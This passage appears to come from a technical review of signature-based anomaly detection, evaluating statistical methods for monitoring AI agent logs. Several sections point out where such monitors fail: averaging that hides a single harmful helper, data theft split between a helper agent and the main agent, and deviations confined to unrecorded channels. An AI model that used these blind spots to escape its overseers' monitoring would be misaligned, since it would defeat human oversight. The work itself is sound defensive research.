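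For real data from the Murchison Widefield Array, a radio telescope, the corpus had 254 clean examples for each frequency. SigNova first flagged one contaminated frequency at reading 110, AOFlagger at reading 200 and SSINS at reading 250. Arrubarrena and colleagues report that SigNova was 3.8 minutes ahead of AOFlagger and 4.6 minutes ahead of SSINS, although at two seconds per reading the gap to AOFlagger is only 3 minutes. Nobody had labelled the true start of the interference, but the early flags fell on the frequency that later became heavily contaminated, which suggests they were right. In simulation, SigNova missed interference that grew over time when it affected only one pair of antennas.

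SigNova uses a search algorithm called Pysegments to locate the interference. The search tests the whole recording first and stops if it is clean. Otherwise it halves the interval repeatedly until it finds a clean stretch, extends that stretch as far as possible, and repeats the search on what remains. The number of tests depends on how many clean stretches there are, not on the length of the recording. This would suit an investigator looking for the odd part of a finished agent run, but a live monitor cannot test a whole run before it ends.

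### Isolation forests and neural networks

An isolation forest splits a dataset at random until every example is alone, and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each one. Anomalies tend to take fewer. *Signature Isolation Forest* (Campi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to paths. At each split, the algorithm picks a random signature term, computes it over a random window of every path, and divides the paths at a random value of that term. It doesn't use a covariance matrix, so the scores stay finite even when there are more terms than examples.

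One test of sensitivity to order used 100 smooth curves. Ninety had a burst of noise early on, and ten had the same kind of burst later. The signature version of isolation forest separated the two groups, but an older isolation forest for curves did not. This may have little to do with order, though, because the signature version examined windows a tenth of each curve's length and could have detected that the late windows of most curves were smooth.

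The signature version had or shared the best AUROC on five of ten real datasets. Its average over all ten was 0.900, compared with 0.899 for an autoencoder, a neural network that flags whatever it reconstructs poorly. A much simpler statistic, which measures how far each curve is from the median relative to the usual spread, averaged 0.913. The data had only one channel, which is unfavourable to signatures. The detectors trained on unlabelled mixtures of normal and anomalous curves, so this is not strictly one-class learning.

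A neural CDE trained to label data "normal" or "abnormal" needs more than normal examples, because otherwise it could learn to always answer "normal". *Precursor-of-Anomaly Detection for Irregular Time Series* (Jhin, Lee and Park, 2023) proposes a detector called PAD, which creates artificial anomalies by inserting stretches of 100 to 500 readings from elsewhere in the normal data. One neural CDE learns to recognise windows that contain these anomalies. Another learns to predict, from the current window, whether the first will classify the next window as anomalous.

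Jhin and colleagues tested PAD on sensor readings from a NASA spacecraft and two model water plants under simulated attack. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, with all the data and with 70 per cent of observations removed. Anomaly Transformer was the strongest of the four alternatives they tested on incomplete data.

| Dataset | PAD, all data | PAD, 70% removed | Anomaly Transformer, 70% removed |
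| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spacecraft | 92.6 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Water treatment | 93.0 | 92.1 | 87.7 |
| Water distribution | 93.0 | 90.1 | 68.5 |

The F1 scores are hard to interpret because they may be averages over the normal and anomalous classes. PAD's F1 of 92.6 on the spacecraft data is below both its precision (94.1) and its recall (94.7), but F1 for a single class always lies between the two. If the averages weight each class by its size, and a tenth of the windows are anomalous, a detector that never raised an alarm would have an F1 of about 85.

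The artificial anomalies also limit what PAD can learn. A splice from one agent run into another would look like an agent abruptly changing task, but a run in which the agent pursues the wrong aim throughout contains no such break.

Another option is to model normal behaviour. *Revealing the temporal dynamics of antibiotic anomalies in the infant gut microbiome* (2025) describes a neural jump ODE, whose hidden state evolves between observations and jumps when a new one arrives. The researchers trained it on simulated series without anomalies, so it learned which values to expect next. Their detector had F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.96 on four types of simulated anomaly. A spike affected the anomaly score only at the moment it occurred, and neighbouring scores contributed almost nothing to detecting it. Averaging anomaly scores over a long agent run could therefore hide a single bad payment.

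### From a score to a false-alarm rate

A conformance of 2.83 means little until the analyst knows how often normal runs score that high. The usual way to find out is to score some normal runs that played no part in training. They have to be separate, because every run in the corpus has a conformance of 0 to itself. If there are n of these held-out runs, the p-value of a new run is

p = (1 + number of held-out runs that score at least as high)/(n + 1).

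If two of 99 held-out runs score at least as high as the new run, p is 3/100. If the new run is normal and comes from the same source as the held-out runs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. A normal run therefore has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm set at p ≤ 0.05. This argument, the basis of conformal prediction, works for any detector and any distribution of normal runs.

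*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) emphasises that the 5 per cent false-alarm rate is only an average over calibration sets. Suppose many teams each collect 99 held-out runs and raise an alarm at p ≤ 0.05. About one team in twenty will have a true false-alarm rate above 9 per cent, because its held-out runs happened to have low scores, and about one in twenty will have a rate below 2 per cent. With 999 held-out runs, nine teams in ten will have a rate between about 4 and 6 per cent.

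Bates and colleagues construct more conservative p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of teams, such as 90 per cent, but the detector may then catch fewer anomalies. Neither kind of p-value remains valid if the normal runs change, for instance because the company updated the agent's model.

### Many runs and many steps

A monitor that runs often will raise many false alarms, even if the false-alarm rate of each test is correct. If it tests each of 100 steps at the 1 per cent level, and the tests are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 63 per cent of normal runs. Real tests on successive steps overlap, which makes the rate per run hard to calculate. Arrubarrena and colleagues raise the same objection to sliding windows.

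A simple solution is to set the threshold from the highest step score in each held-out run. Each new run then counts as one test, regardless of when an alarm occurs. This raises the threshold, so the monitor will miss more weak anomalies.

For a batch of finished runs, an analyst can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate (the expected share of flagged runs that are normal) to a chosen level q. The procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k runs with the smallest p-values. For example, suppose ten runs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03 and seven values above 0.2. With q = 0.10, the three smallest meet their thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and the rest exceed theirs, so the procedure flags three runs.

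All the p-values depend on the same held-out runs, so they are not independent, but Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps its guarantee on average. The procedure does need plenty of held-out data. With 99 held-out runs, no p-value can be below 0.01, so in a batch of 1,000 runs with q = 0.10, the procedure flags either at least 100 runs or none. If only one run were harmful and the rest were normal, it would probably miss that run, however strange it was.

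Other procedures, such as Fisher's test, lose their guarantee altogether. This test adds up the logarithms of the p-values in a batch to check whether the batch contains any anomalies. An operator might use it to see whether a new version of an agent behaves like the old one. If the held-out runs have unusually low scores, every p-value in the batch tends to be too small, and the errors add up. Bates and colleagues show that with large samples and three times as many new runs as held-out runs, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a real rate of 20.5 per cent. The real rate approaches 50 per cent as the batch grows relative to the held-out set.

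### A hidden spike and modified RNA

Gasteratos and colleagues measured these effects by simulating 100 researchers. Normal paths were Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose successive movements are independent. Abnormal paths had an added disturbance that started at a random time and rose very steeply at first. Each researcher had 2,000 normal paths, half for estimating the expected signature and half for calculating p-values. Each then tested 50 batches of 1,000 paths, and a tenth of the paths were abnormal.

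Averaged over the researchers, the false-alarm rate stayed at its target of 1 per cent and the false discovery rate at its target of 10 per cent. Individual researchers' rates were higher or lower, as the theory predicts. Fitting a smooth curve to the highest normal scores made the false-alarm rates less variable and kept more researchers within the target. However, the curve used 100,000 normal paths, while the ordinary p-values used 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

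A perfect detector exists in theory once the disturbance exceeds a critical strength of √8 (about 2.83), because the two processes then produce entirely different sets of paths. But the AUROC of the distance to the expected signature improved gradually as the disturbance grew, with no jump at √8. Processes that are perfectly distinguishable in theory can therefore still be hard to tell apart using truncated signatures of sampled paths.

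The same researchers used a one-class SVM to detect chemical modifications in RNA. A nanopore sequencer draws each molecule through a tiny hole and records an electrical current, which changes when the molecule is modified. They trained the SVM on level-6 signatures of 3,000 unmodified reads for each site on the molecule and calculated p-values from 100,000 other unmodified reads. At a false discovery level of 0.20, this SVM detected more of each of the three modifications in the sample than one using only the signal's average current and duration.

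This is good evidence that the shape of a signal can reveal changes that simple averages miss. But such a test can use a lot of normal data, and few companies have 103,000 comparable, trustworthy runs of an agent on one task. At this level, up to a fifth of the flags would also be false on average.

### Limits on thresholds and on detection

Gasteratos and colleagues also derive limits on both kinds of error that do not depend on a calibration sample. Consider a score that is a weighted sum of signature terms up to level N, with an alarm above a threshold r. If the normal process is Gaussian, the false-alarm rate is at most

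exp(−C (r/‖w‖)^(2/N)),

where ‖w‖ is the size of the weights and C is a constant. To guarantee a rate of α, the threshold must therefore grow in proportion to log(1/α) raised to the power N/2. Tightening α from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent doubles the logarithm, which doubles the threshold at level 2 but multiplies it by eight at level 6.

The threshold must rise because high-order terms amplify ordinary variation. If a normal run moves twice as far as usual along the same route, its second-order terms are 4 times as large and its sixth-order terms 64 times as large. With a lower threshold, the detector would flag many such runs.

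The result extends to other random processes, including many produced by smooth differential equations driven by Gaussian noise. In this version, the threshold also includes a factor equal to the number of channels raised to the power N, which is 25 for five channels at level 2, 625 for five channels at level 4, and 4,096 for 64 channels at level 2. The formula gives a sufficient threshold rather than the lowest one that would work, so held-out data may support a much lower one. The theorem assumes continuous paths with suitably rare extremes, and nobody has shown that agent logs meet these conditions.

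A higher truncation level lets the score respond to more kinds of difference, but the analyst has to weigh this against the higher threshold.

The other theorem gives a minimum for the share of anomalies the detector misses. It uses the relative entropy H, which measures how different the abnormal process is from the normal one. H is the average, over abnormal runs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each run is under the abnormal process than under the normal one. Suppose normal agents contact an outside address in 10 per cent of runs. If abnormal agents do so in 20 per cent, H is 0.2 × log(2) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) = 0.04. If they do so in 90 per cent, H is 1.76.

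When g(H) + m is above 1, the theorem has the form

share missed ≥ 1 − K (g(H) + m),

where g is an increasing function, m reflects the typical size of normal paths, and K gets smaller as the threshold rises. If K = 0.1, m = 2 and g(H) = 1, the detector must miss at least 70 per cent of the anomalies. An abnormal process close to the normal one has a small H, so a detector with a high threshold will miss most of what it does.

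The bound is uninformative when K (g(H) + m) is 1 or more, because the share missed can never be below zero. This always happens when H is infinite, as it is if abnormal agents sometimes do something that normal agents never do. The theorem then neither guarantees good detection nor rules it out. H depends only on the recorded paths, so it is zero if abnormal agents differ from normal ones only in something that no channel records.

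## Evidence from computer event logs and streams of text

Computer event logs and written posts resemble an agent's records more than pen strokes or ship tracks do, because they consist of discrete actions and language. Given labelled examples, a signature method distinguished malicious from ordinary processes on one computer almost perfectly. A network built around signatures detected changes of mood in text better than a similar recurrent network on one dataset and equally well on another.

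### Turning processes into trees of paths

A running program, called a process, can start child processes, which can start their own. Security software logs what each process does. In *SK-Tree*, Cochrane, Foster and colleagues (2021) turned such logs into "streaming trees" to detect malicious software.

Whenever a process starts a child, its path splits into two branches, one for the parent and one for the child. Each branch is a complete path that begins with the original process, so the two have the same history up to the split. Every branch has 23 channels. The first three are time, the branch's depth in the tree, and the number of processes it has started. At a split, the depth rises by 1 on the child's branch and the number of processes started rises by 1 on the parent's. The other 20 channels count events by type, such as loading a module or deleting a file. The researchers didn't use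 other details in the log, such as file names and network ports.

The same structure would suit an agent that starts helper agents. Suppose an agent reads a file, starts a helper, and then sends a message while the helper reads two more files. The main branch is "read, start helper, send", and the helper's branch is "read, go one level deeper, read, read". The structure doesn't require placing the message before or after the helper's reads in a single sequence, although the time channel still records when each happened.

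### Measuring the distance between two trees

SK-Tree weights every branch of a tree equally and compares two trees by the distance between the average signatures of their branches. This distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) because it equals the largest difference between a function's mean over one tree's branches and its mean over the other's, among all functions of limited size that the kernel can express.

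The signature kernel k makes MMD computable without listing any signature terms. If one tree has branches xᵢ and the other has branches yⱼ, then

MMD² = average of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 × average of k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

In the earlier example, the kernel value was 5.20 for the read-then-send path with itself and 3.56 for that path with send-then-read. Suppose both branches of tree A read and then send, while tree B has one such branch and one that sends first. The average kernel value is 5.20 within A, 4.38 within B and 4.38 between them, so MMD² is 5.20 + 4.38 − 2 × 4.38 = 0.82. If both of B's branches sent first, MMD² would be 3.28.

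The formula that Cochrane, Foster and colleagues print leaves out comparisons of a branch with itself. Leaving them out is a standard correction for random samples, but the branches of a tree are not a random sample. In the example, the correction would make the distance between A and B zero. It also divides by zero when a process has no children. Anyone who reuses the method should therefore keep the self-comparisons.

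The next step converts the distance into a similarity score, exp(−σ² MMD²), where the analyst chooses σ. With σ = 1, A and B have a similarity of 0.44. A support vector machine (SVM) then scores a new tree by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training trees. Similarity to malicious trees raises the score, and similarity to ordinary ones lowers it. This SVM needs labelled examples of both kinds, unlike the one-class SVM in the previous section.

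Comparing trees takes a lot of computation. The experiment below used 4,199 trees, which make about 8.8 million pairs. If both trees in a pair have ten branches, the program has to solve the kernel's equation 100 times just to compare one tree's branches with the other's.

### A test on one computer

The data came from OpTC, a collection that the US defence research agency DARPA released in 2020. It records several days of activity on an isolated network of 1,000 computers. Hired attackers broke into the network on three of those days. Cochrane, Foster and colleagues labelled a process as malicious if it appeared in the attackers' written account or descended from a process that did.

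The researchers used one computer's records from the first day of the attack and chose that computer because it had the greatest proportion of malicious activity. They cut each process into 15-minute windows, made a tree from each window and discarded trees with fewer than 2 or more than 200 events. They then divided the remaining 4,199 trees at random into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.98.

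This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers didn't test any other method on the same trees. A classifier given only the final counts of the 20 event types might have done just as well, in which case neither the order of events nor the branching would have helped. The random split could also put one window from a process in the training set and another, perhaps minutes apart, in the test set, so the SVM may have learned to recognise particular processes from that day's attack. A more convincing test would train on one attack and test on a different one on another computer.

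A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. If the scores of malicious and ordinary trees follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90 per cent of malicious trees also flags about 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If one tree in a thousand is malicious, fewer than one alarm in fifty is correct.

### Helpers that report back

Streaming trees split but never rejoin, whereas a helper agent usually returns its results to the agent that started it. Suppose a helper reads customer records and passes them to the main agent, which sends them to an outside address. The read is on the helper's branch and the send is on the main branch, so S(read, send) is zero on both, although it would be 1 if the log were a single sequence. One remedy is to add the helper's counts to the main branch when the helper reports back, so that the read comes before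 the send there.

Averaging over branches can also hide a single harmful helper. If trees A and B each had ten branches and only one branch in B sent first, MMD² would fall from 0.82 to 0.03.

*The Needle is a Thread* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding a few malicious events in a very large process tree. Its algorithm looks for approximate matches between two trees to recover the sequence of events they share. On the ACME4 dataset, the recovered sequences captured a meaningful part of the malicious event but not all of it. As the researchers acknowledge, a real event may not lie on a single path through the tree. A theft divided between a helper and the main agent may not either.

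### Finding changes of mood in dated posts

SK-Tree reduces each event to a count, but much of an agent's record is text. *An efficient representation of chronological events in medical texts* (2020) was an early attempt to apply signatures to the order of events in written records. *Sequential Path Signature Networks for Personalised Longitudinal Language Modeling* (Tseriotou, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2023) used signatures to find changes in a person's mood from a series of online posts.

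Their model labels each post as a switch (a sudden change of mood), an escalation (a gradual change) or no change. One dataset has 18,702 posts from TalkLife, a peer-support network for mental health, and 4.7 per cent of them are switches. The other has 6,205 posts from Reddit, and 6.6 per cent are switches. Finding the step where an agent's stated reasoning turns away from its task would be a similar problem, because such steps are presumably rare and recognising them requires the earlier text.

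The pipeline starts with Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns each post into 384 numbers. A signature with 384 channels would have about 57 million terms at truncation level 3, so the pipeline shrinks the vectors with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar posts close together, and then with a small trained layer.

To label a post, the model divides the 29 most recent posts into nine overlapping windows of five. Within each window, it computes the log-signature of the first two posts, then the first three, and so on. An LSTM processes this series of log-signatures, and another log-signature compresses the LSTM's output into one summary of the window. Another recurrent network combines the nine summaries. A classifier then receives the combined history, the original 384 numbers for the current post and the post's date. The model uses no later posts, so it could run live.

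The table shows the average F1 over the three labels, with each label counting equally. All the models except the first use Sentence-BERT vectors.

| Model | TalkLife | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "no change" | 0.305 | 0.280 |
| Current post only | 0.533 | 0.550 |
| Current post and the average of earlier posts | 0.535 | 0.605 |
| Recurrent network without signatures | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| One signature window | 0.556 | 0.614 |
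| Full signature network | 0.563 | 0.652 |

On Reddit, the earlier posts helped a great deal, but a recurrent network without signatures used them just as well. On TalkLife, they helped much less, and the signature network gained the most from them. Its lead on TalkLife also depends on which model it is compared with. A recurrent network that used vectors from a language model fine-tuned on this task scored 0.561, almost the same as the signature network, though it was about 50% larger. A similar network that also had access to later posts scored 0.580.

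These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the signature, because the signature network also differs from its rivals in its windows, its compression of the vectors and its extra LSTM. The researchers didn't report a test that replaced only the log-signature layers with something simpler, such as an average.

The scores are also low for a monitor. On TalkLife, the signature network had a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.29 for switches. In 1,000 posts with 47 switches, it would flag about 41 posts, about 14 of them correctly. Its overall score began to fall when the last change of mood was more than 12 posts back, a short distance compared with a long agent run.

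### Order without timing

The posts are dated, but the path has no time channel, so the signatures in this model reflect only the order of the posts. Tseriotou and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a handicap on long timelines with very uneven gaps between posts.

*Exciting Mood Changes* (Hills, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence about timing. The median gap between posts was about one hour on TalkLife and 23 hours on Reddit, while the mean gaps were 7 and 55 hours. Means so far above the medians suggest that users post in bursts separated by long silences.

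Their model uses no signatures. A language model and a second network first turn each post into a vector that reflects the posts before it. The model then adds the vectors of earlier posts, each with the weight

ε exp(−β × time since that post),

where training sets ε and β. If ε = 1 and β = 0.1 per hour, a post from an hour ago has a weight of 0.90 and one from 55 hours ago a weight of 0.004. This formula comes from the Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes others more likely.

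Hills and colleagues report that their model did better than earlier ones on the Reddit data, and that timing mattered for detecting subtle and rare changes.

### Larger language models on the same task

A monitoring team could instead show the whole history to a large language model and ask it for a label. *LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Given three worked examples, the largest model scored 0.30 on TalkLife, about the same as always answering "no change". After further training on labelled sequences, including TalkLife posts, it scored 0.38.

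Both scores are well below the signature network's 0.563, but the comparison is only rough because the two studies divided the data differently. Ali and colleagues also used only models they could run themselves, partly because the posts are so sensitive, so the results don't show what the strongest current models could do.

The training method adds signals about each post's position in the sequence. On a 7-billion-parameter model, removing these signals cut the TalkLife score from 0.32 to 0.06. But removing either the method's ordering of training tasks or its extra training objective based on earlier posts had the same effect. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from information about order.

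In a more direct test of order, the researchers shuffled the earlier posts in 150 examples and inserted the resulting activations into otherwise normal runs. This hurt the trained model much more than the original one, which suggests that the trained model relied on the order of the posts. But the original model had scored at most 0.06 on TalkLife, so its accuracy could not have fallen much.

### Wording and meaning

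A signature can also summarise the words in a single sentence. Singh and Agarwal (2026), in *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints*, gave each word a vector, joined the vectors into a path and took its signature. They then checked how closely the distance between two sentences' signatures tracked differences in their wording. The table gives correlations for word vectors of 50 numbers. Edit distance is the number of character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, while word overlap ignores order.

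| Summary of the sentence | Correlation with edit distance | Correlation with word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the word vectors | 0.036 | 0.662 |
| Signature, level 1 | 0.367 | 0.352 |
| Signature, level 2 | 0.351 | 0.690 |
| Signature, level 3 | 0.388 | 0.699 |

Level 1 of the signature accounts for nearly all of the improvement in edit distance, and it contains only the difference between the last word's vector and the first word's. The words in between and their order added almost nothing on this measure, although Singh and Agarwal attribute the improvement to the signature's record of the sentence's path from word to word. In a separate test with shuffled sentences, the distance between signatures did grow with the amount of shuffling.

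These correlations concern wording rather than meaning. A path built from word vectors would move even if an agent only rephrased its plan. Using one vector per message, as the mood model does, should reduce this problem because Sentence-BERT is designed to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

The number of terms again limited the size of the vectors. At level 3, the signature has 127,550 terms for vectors of 50 numbers and just over a million for vectors of 100, so the researchers stopped at 50 to avoid running out of memory. Many of the terms turned out to be redundant, however. When the researchers used PCA to compress the level-2 signature from 2,550 terms to a tenth as many, the correlation with edit distance fell from 0.351 to 0.292, but the correlation with word overlap barely changed.

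## Turning an agent's log into a path without too many dimensions

The number of channels an analyst takes from an agent's log largely determines whether a path method can work on it. Even five action counts can produce more signature terms than there are runs to learn from, and the components of an activation vector produce millions. Analysts therefore usually have to compress the data into fewer channels, which always loses some information.

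### Choosing the channels

The simplest encoding has one channel per type of action, and each channel counts how often the agent has taken that type of action. If we sort the refund run's actions into reads, tests, edits and messages, its path ends at (4, 3, 2, 1). The term S(edit, test) is 3 because there are three pairs in which an edit comes before a test. If the agent had taken the same actions but run all its tests before editing anything, the totals would be the same, but this term would be 0.

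Counts leave out the details of each action, such as which file the agent opened. The analyst can keep some of these details by splitting a channel, for example by counting messages to the team separately from messages to outside addresses.

Another common encoding, one-hot, sets the current action's channel to 1 and all the others to 0. On its own, it works poorly with signatures because different runs can have the same signature. The run "read, send, read" goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and straight back, so it has the same signature as a single read. Fifteen reads in a row also have that signature, because the path never moves. Adding the step number as a channel fixes both problems.

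An embedding, the vector that a language model assigns to a piece of text, can represent the content of each step. It preserves much more detail than a count but adds hundreds of channels. For activations, the analyst can instead measure them along a few directions chosen in advance. For example, the analyst can subtract the average activation on ordinary requests from the average on requests about payments, then record how far each step's activation lies along the resulting direction. This gives one channel per direction but discards any change at right angles to those directions.

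The analyst also has to choose between step number and clock time. In the refund run, three test runs take 285 of the 371 seconds, so a clock channel changes mostly during three of the ten steps. A two-day wait would be far longer than all the other steps combined. Step number increases equally at every step but doesn't show the waits. Using both requires one more channel.

The scale of the time channel matters too. Tóth, Oberhauser and Szabó (2023), in *Random Fourier Signature Features*, tried five weights for it, from 1 to 10,000, and chose among them by cross-validation on labelled data. A one-class detector has no labelled anomalies to guide that choice. This is a problem for ordinary distances and signature kernels, but not for the variance norm, which doesn't depend on the channel's units.

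### Points between two actions

*pySigLib* (Shmelev and Salvi, 2025) follows the usual practice of joining recorded points with straight lines. For an agent's log, this creates intermediate points that don't correspond to anything the agent did. Halfway between "read" and "send", a one-hot path is at (1/2, 1/2), which doesn't represent any action. A file count going from 2 to 3 passes through 2.5, and a line between two embeddings may pass close to the embedding of an unrelated sentence.

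Joining the logged steps with straight lines is mostly harmless. The signature of a straight piece depends only on the change from one end to the other, so the points in between don't affect the information it holds. A neural CDE doesn't use those points as inputs either, because its learned function takes the hidden state and not the path's position. If an agent reads a file and sends a message in the same step, both counts rise together and S(read, send) is 1/2, midway between its values for the two possible orders, which is sensible when the order is unknown.

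Joining log entries with straight lines can make different sequences of actions indistinguishable when one channel holds a code number for each action. Suppose 1 means read, 2 means edit and 3 means send. The line from read to send passes through edit. Extra points on a straight line don't change a signature, so "read, send" and "read, edit, send" have identical signatures.

Missing entries also distort an agent's log more than a recording of smooth movement. If a pen recording loses a point, the straight line between the neighbouring points usually passes close to it. If a one-hot log of "read, edit, send" loses the edit, S(edit, send) falls from 1/2 to 0. Cumulative counts are somewhat safer if the next entry still gives the correct totals. The edit and the send then appear to happen together, so S(edit, send) falls from 1 to 1/2, but the totals still include the edit.

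### More terms than runs

The signature of a path with d channels, truncated at level N, has 1 + d + d² + … + dᴺ = (dᴺ⁺¹ − 1)/(d − 1) terms, including the constant 1 at the start. The log-signature has no constant term.

| Channels | Level | Signature terms | Log-signature terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 781 | 205 |
| 10 (the same five after lead-lag) | 4 | 11,111 | 2,860 |
| 64 | 3 | 266,305 | 89,440 |
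| 5,120 | 2 | 26,219,521 | 13,109,760 |

The log-signature is shorter by a factor of roughly N, which helps little when the signature has millions of terms.

The main problem with so many terms is that 100 normal runs are too few for the variance norm. As explained earlier, 100 runs vary in at most 99 independent directions, and the variance norm gives an infinite score to any run that differs from them in another direction. With 64 channels at level 3, there are at least 266,205 other directions, so almost every new run gets an infinite score, however ordinary it is. Even the smallest log-signature in the table, with 205 terms, is too large for 100 runs. Storage is a smaller problem, because 26 million terms take up about 105 MB per run in single precision, and 100 such runs would fit on a laptop's disk.

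There are two common workarounds. One is to ignore the directions in which the normal runs don't vary, but a new run that moves in those directions is doing something that no normal run did. The other is to add a small constant to every variance, which makes all scores finite but dependent on the constant and on the units of each channel.

Cochrane and colleagues suggest splitting the normal runs at random into two halves and computing R, the median distance from a run in the second half to its nearest neighbour in the first. A new run is suspicious only to the extent that its own nearest-neighbour distance exceeds R. If R is very large, there are too many features for the number of runs, and the analyst needs to use fewer.

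### Using fewer channels or fewer terms

PCA can reduce the dimension of activations before the signature is computed. It is fitted to individual steps, so 100 runs of ten steps supply 1,000 vectors, although vectors from the same run tend to be similar. If 64 components are kept, as Yeh and colleagues do for agents, the signature up to level 3 still has 266,305 terms. A signature detector trained on a few hundred runs would need closer to five components. PCA also discards directions with little variation, even when they matter.

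Random projection replaces the channels with a smaller number of random mixtures of them. Because it doesn't favour the directions with the most variation, it doesn't systematically remove quiet ones, but it does blend them with louder ones. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection roughly preserves the distances between points, and the number of mixtures required grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Even so, a standard version of the lemma requires about 1,600 mixtures to keep every squared distance among 1,000 vectors within 20 per cent of its original value, which would give about 2.5 million signature terms at level 2. Five or ten mixtures may work in practice, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that they will.

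Another option, from Morrill and colleagues' survey of signature methods, is to compute separate signatures for small groups of channels. Splitting 64 components into 16 groups of four and adding the step number to each group gives 16 × 781 = 12,496 terms at level 4, compared with 18 million for all 65 channels together. The drawback is that no term captures the order of changes in different groups.

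The analyst can also keep all the channels and compute only some of the terms. *pathsig* (Nygaard, 2026) presents a library that accepts any list of terms, or a weight for each channel and a limit on the total weight of a term. Suppose five action counts each have weight 1, 64 activation components each have weight 2, and the limit is 4. A term can then involve up to four actions, one component and up to two actions, or two components. This gives 10,381 terms, compared with 23 million for all 69 channels up to level 4. This works well if the analyst is right about which combinations matter, but the selected terms would not capture a pattern that involves three activation components in sequence.

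### Avoiding the full list of terms

The signature kernel avoids the list, but its computation grows with the square of the number of runs and, for runs of similar length, with the square of their length. Shmelev and Salvi compared 128 pairs of paths, each with 1,024 points and 32 channels, in 0.065 seconds on a laptop's graphics card. At that rate, the half-million comparisons among 1,000 runs would take about four minutes, and the five billion among 100,000 runs would take a month. Paths ten times as long would multiply either time by about 100.

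Jagged paths require more computation. Lemercier and Lyons (2024), in *A High Order Solver for Signature Kernels*, explain that the numerical error is proportional to the product of the solver's step sizes along the two paths, and that paths that oscillate a lot need small steps. Halving both step sizes quadruples the number of grid cells. Activations may well cause this problem, since thousands of components can change at every step. Lemercier and Lyons propose summarising each stretch of a path by its log-signature and solving a larger system of equations on a coarser grid.

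A kernel also doesn't solve the shortage of runs, because a variance norm built from a kernel on 100 runs still relies on variation in at most 99 directions.

Tóth and colleagues developed random Fourier signature features, which approximate the kernel with a list of fixed length. The method starts from a measure of similarity between single points, such as a Gaussian that falls as the points move apart. It replaces each point x with cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) for many random vectors w, and inner products of these features approximate the similarity. It then computes a compressed version of the signature terms formed from changes in the features. Computation time grows in proportion to both the number of runs and their length, so doubling either one doubles the time instead of quadrupling it.

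On 23 classification datasets with up to 1,000 series each, the exact truncated kernel averaged 75.6 per cent accuracy. Two versions of the random features, with about 1,000 numbers per series, averaged 74.0 and 73.8 per cent. On a million series of satellite measurements, where Tóth and colleagues considered the exact kernel infeasible, the better version reached 74.5 per cent. Random features that treat each series as one long vector reached 71.8 per cent, but they need series of equal length, and agent runs vary in length. These tests were all supervised, and a random error too small to affect classification could still hide a faint anomaly.

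Low-rank methods restrict the weights that a detector gives to the signature terms. With 64 channels, choosing the third-order weights freely means fitting 262,144 numbers. A rank-one method sets the weight of S(i, j, k) to aᵢbⱼcₖ, which takes 3 × 64 = 192 numbers. The weighted sum then measures one pattern, movement in direction a, then b, then c. Few useful rules are that simple, so the Seq2Tens model in Tóth's thesis combines many such patterns and stacks several layers of them. The directions have to be learned in training, so the method suits supervised detectors more naturally than one-class ones.

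Randomised signatures need no such training. The program draws a random matrix Aᵢ and a random vector bᵢ for each channel, starts from a random state Z, and updates it at each step by

Z ← Z + Σ σ(AᵢZ + bᵢ) × (change in channel i),

where σ is a fixed function. This is a neural CDE with random weights that nobody trains. A linear model then learns to read the state. Cuchiero, Gonon and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete-time signatures and randomness in reservoir computing*, supplied the argument behind this approach. They used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to prove that a small random system can approximate a much larger one whose state resembles a signature. Their guarantee covers only outputs on which older inputs have a fading influence. It therefore may not cover a monitor that must remember at step 900 that the agent opened a password file at step 3.

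Monzio Compagnoni, Scampicchio and colleagues (2022), in *On the effectiveness of Randomized Signatures as Reservoir for Learning Rough Dynamics*, report that about 190 random features reproduced all 1,111,110 terms of a ten-channel signature up to level 6, with an error of 10⁻⁴. However, they fitted the regression on about 100 time points of a single path. A regression with more features than data points can match almost any numbers, so the result doesn't show that 190 features would be enough for a new path.

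Their tests on new paths are more convincing. On one simulated process, 50 random features had a relative error of 0.00001 after 1.6 seconds of training, while a neural CDE had an error of 0.08 after 55 minutes. But this process follows a linear equation, which suits a method with a linear output. On a nonlinear process with 101 observations per series, the error was almost four times as large with uneven sampling as with even sampling.

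### Running times

Current software computes truncated signatures fast enough for most action logs. The table shows the times Shmelev and Salvi measured on a laptop processor for computing the level-4 signatures of 128 paths, each with 1,024 points and 16 channels. Each signature has 69,905 terms.

| Library | Parallel computation | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| esig | No | 34.8 |
| iisignature | No | 14.3 |
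| pySigLib | No | 1.15 |
| Signatory | Yes | 2.21 |
| pySigLib | Yes | 0.30 |

At the fastest rate, each run takes about two milliseconds, far less than an agent's own steps.

Nygaard's library is faster still on a data-centre graphics card. Across 775 combinations of settings, Nygaard measured median speed-ups of 40 times over pySigLib and 12 times over another library, keras_sig. The comparison with pySigLib is uneven because pySigLib computed its signatures on an ordinary processor.

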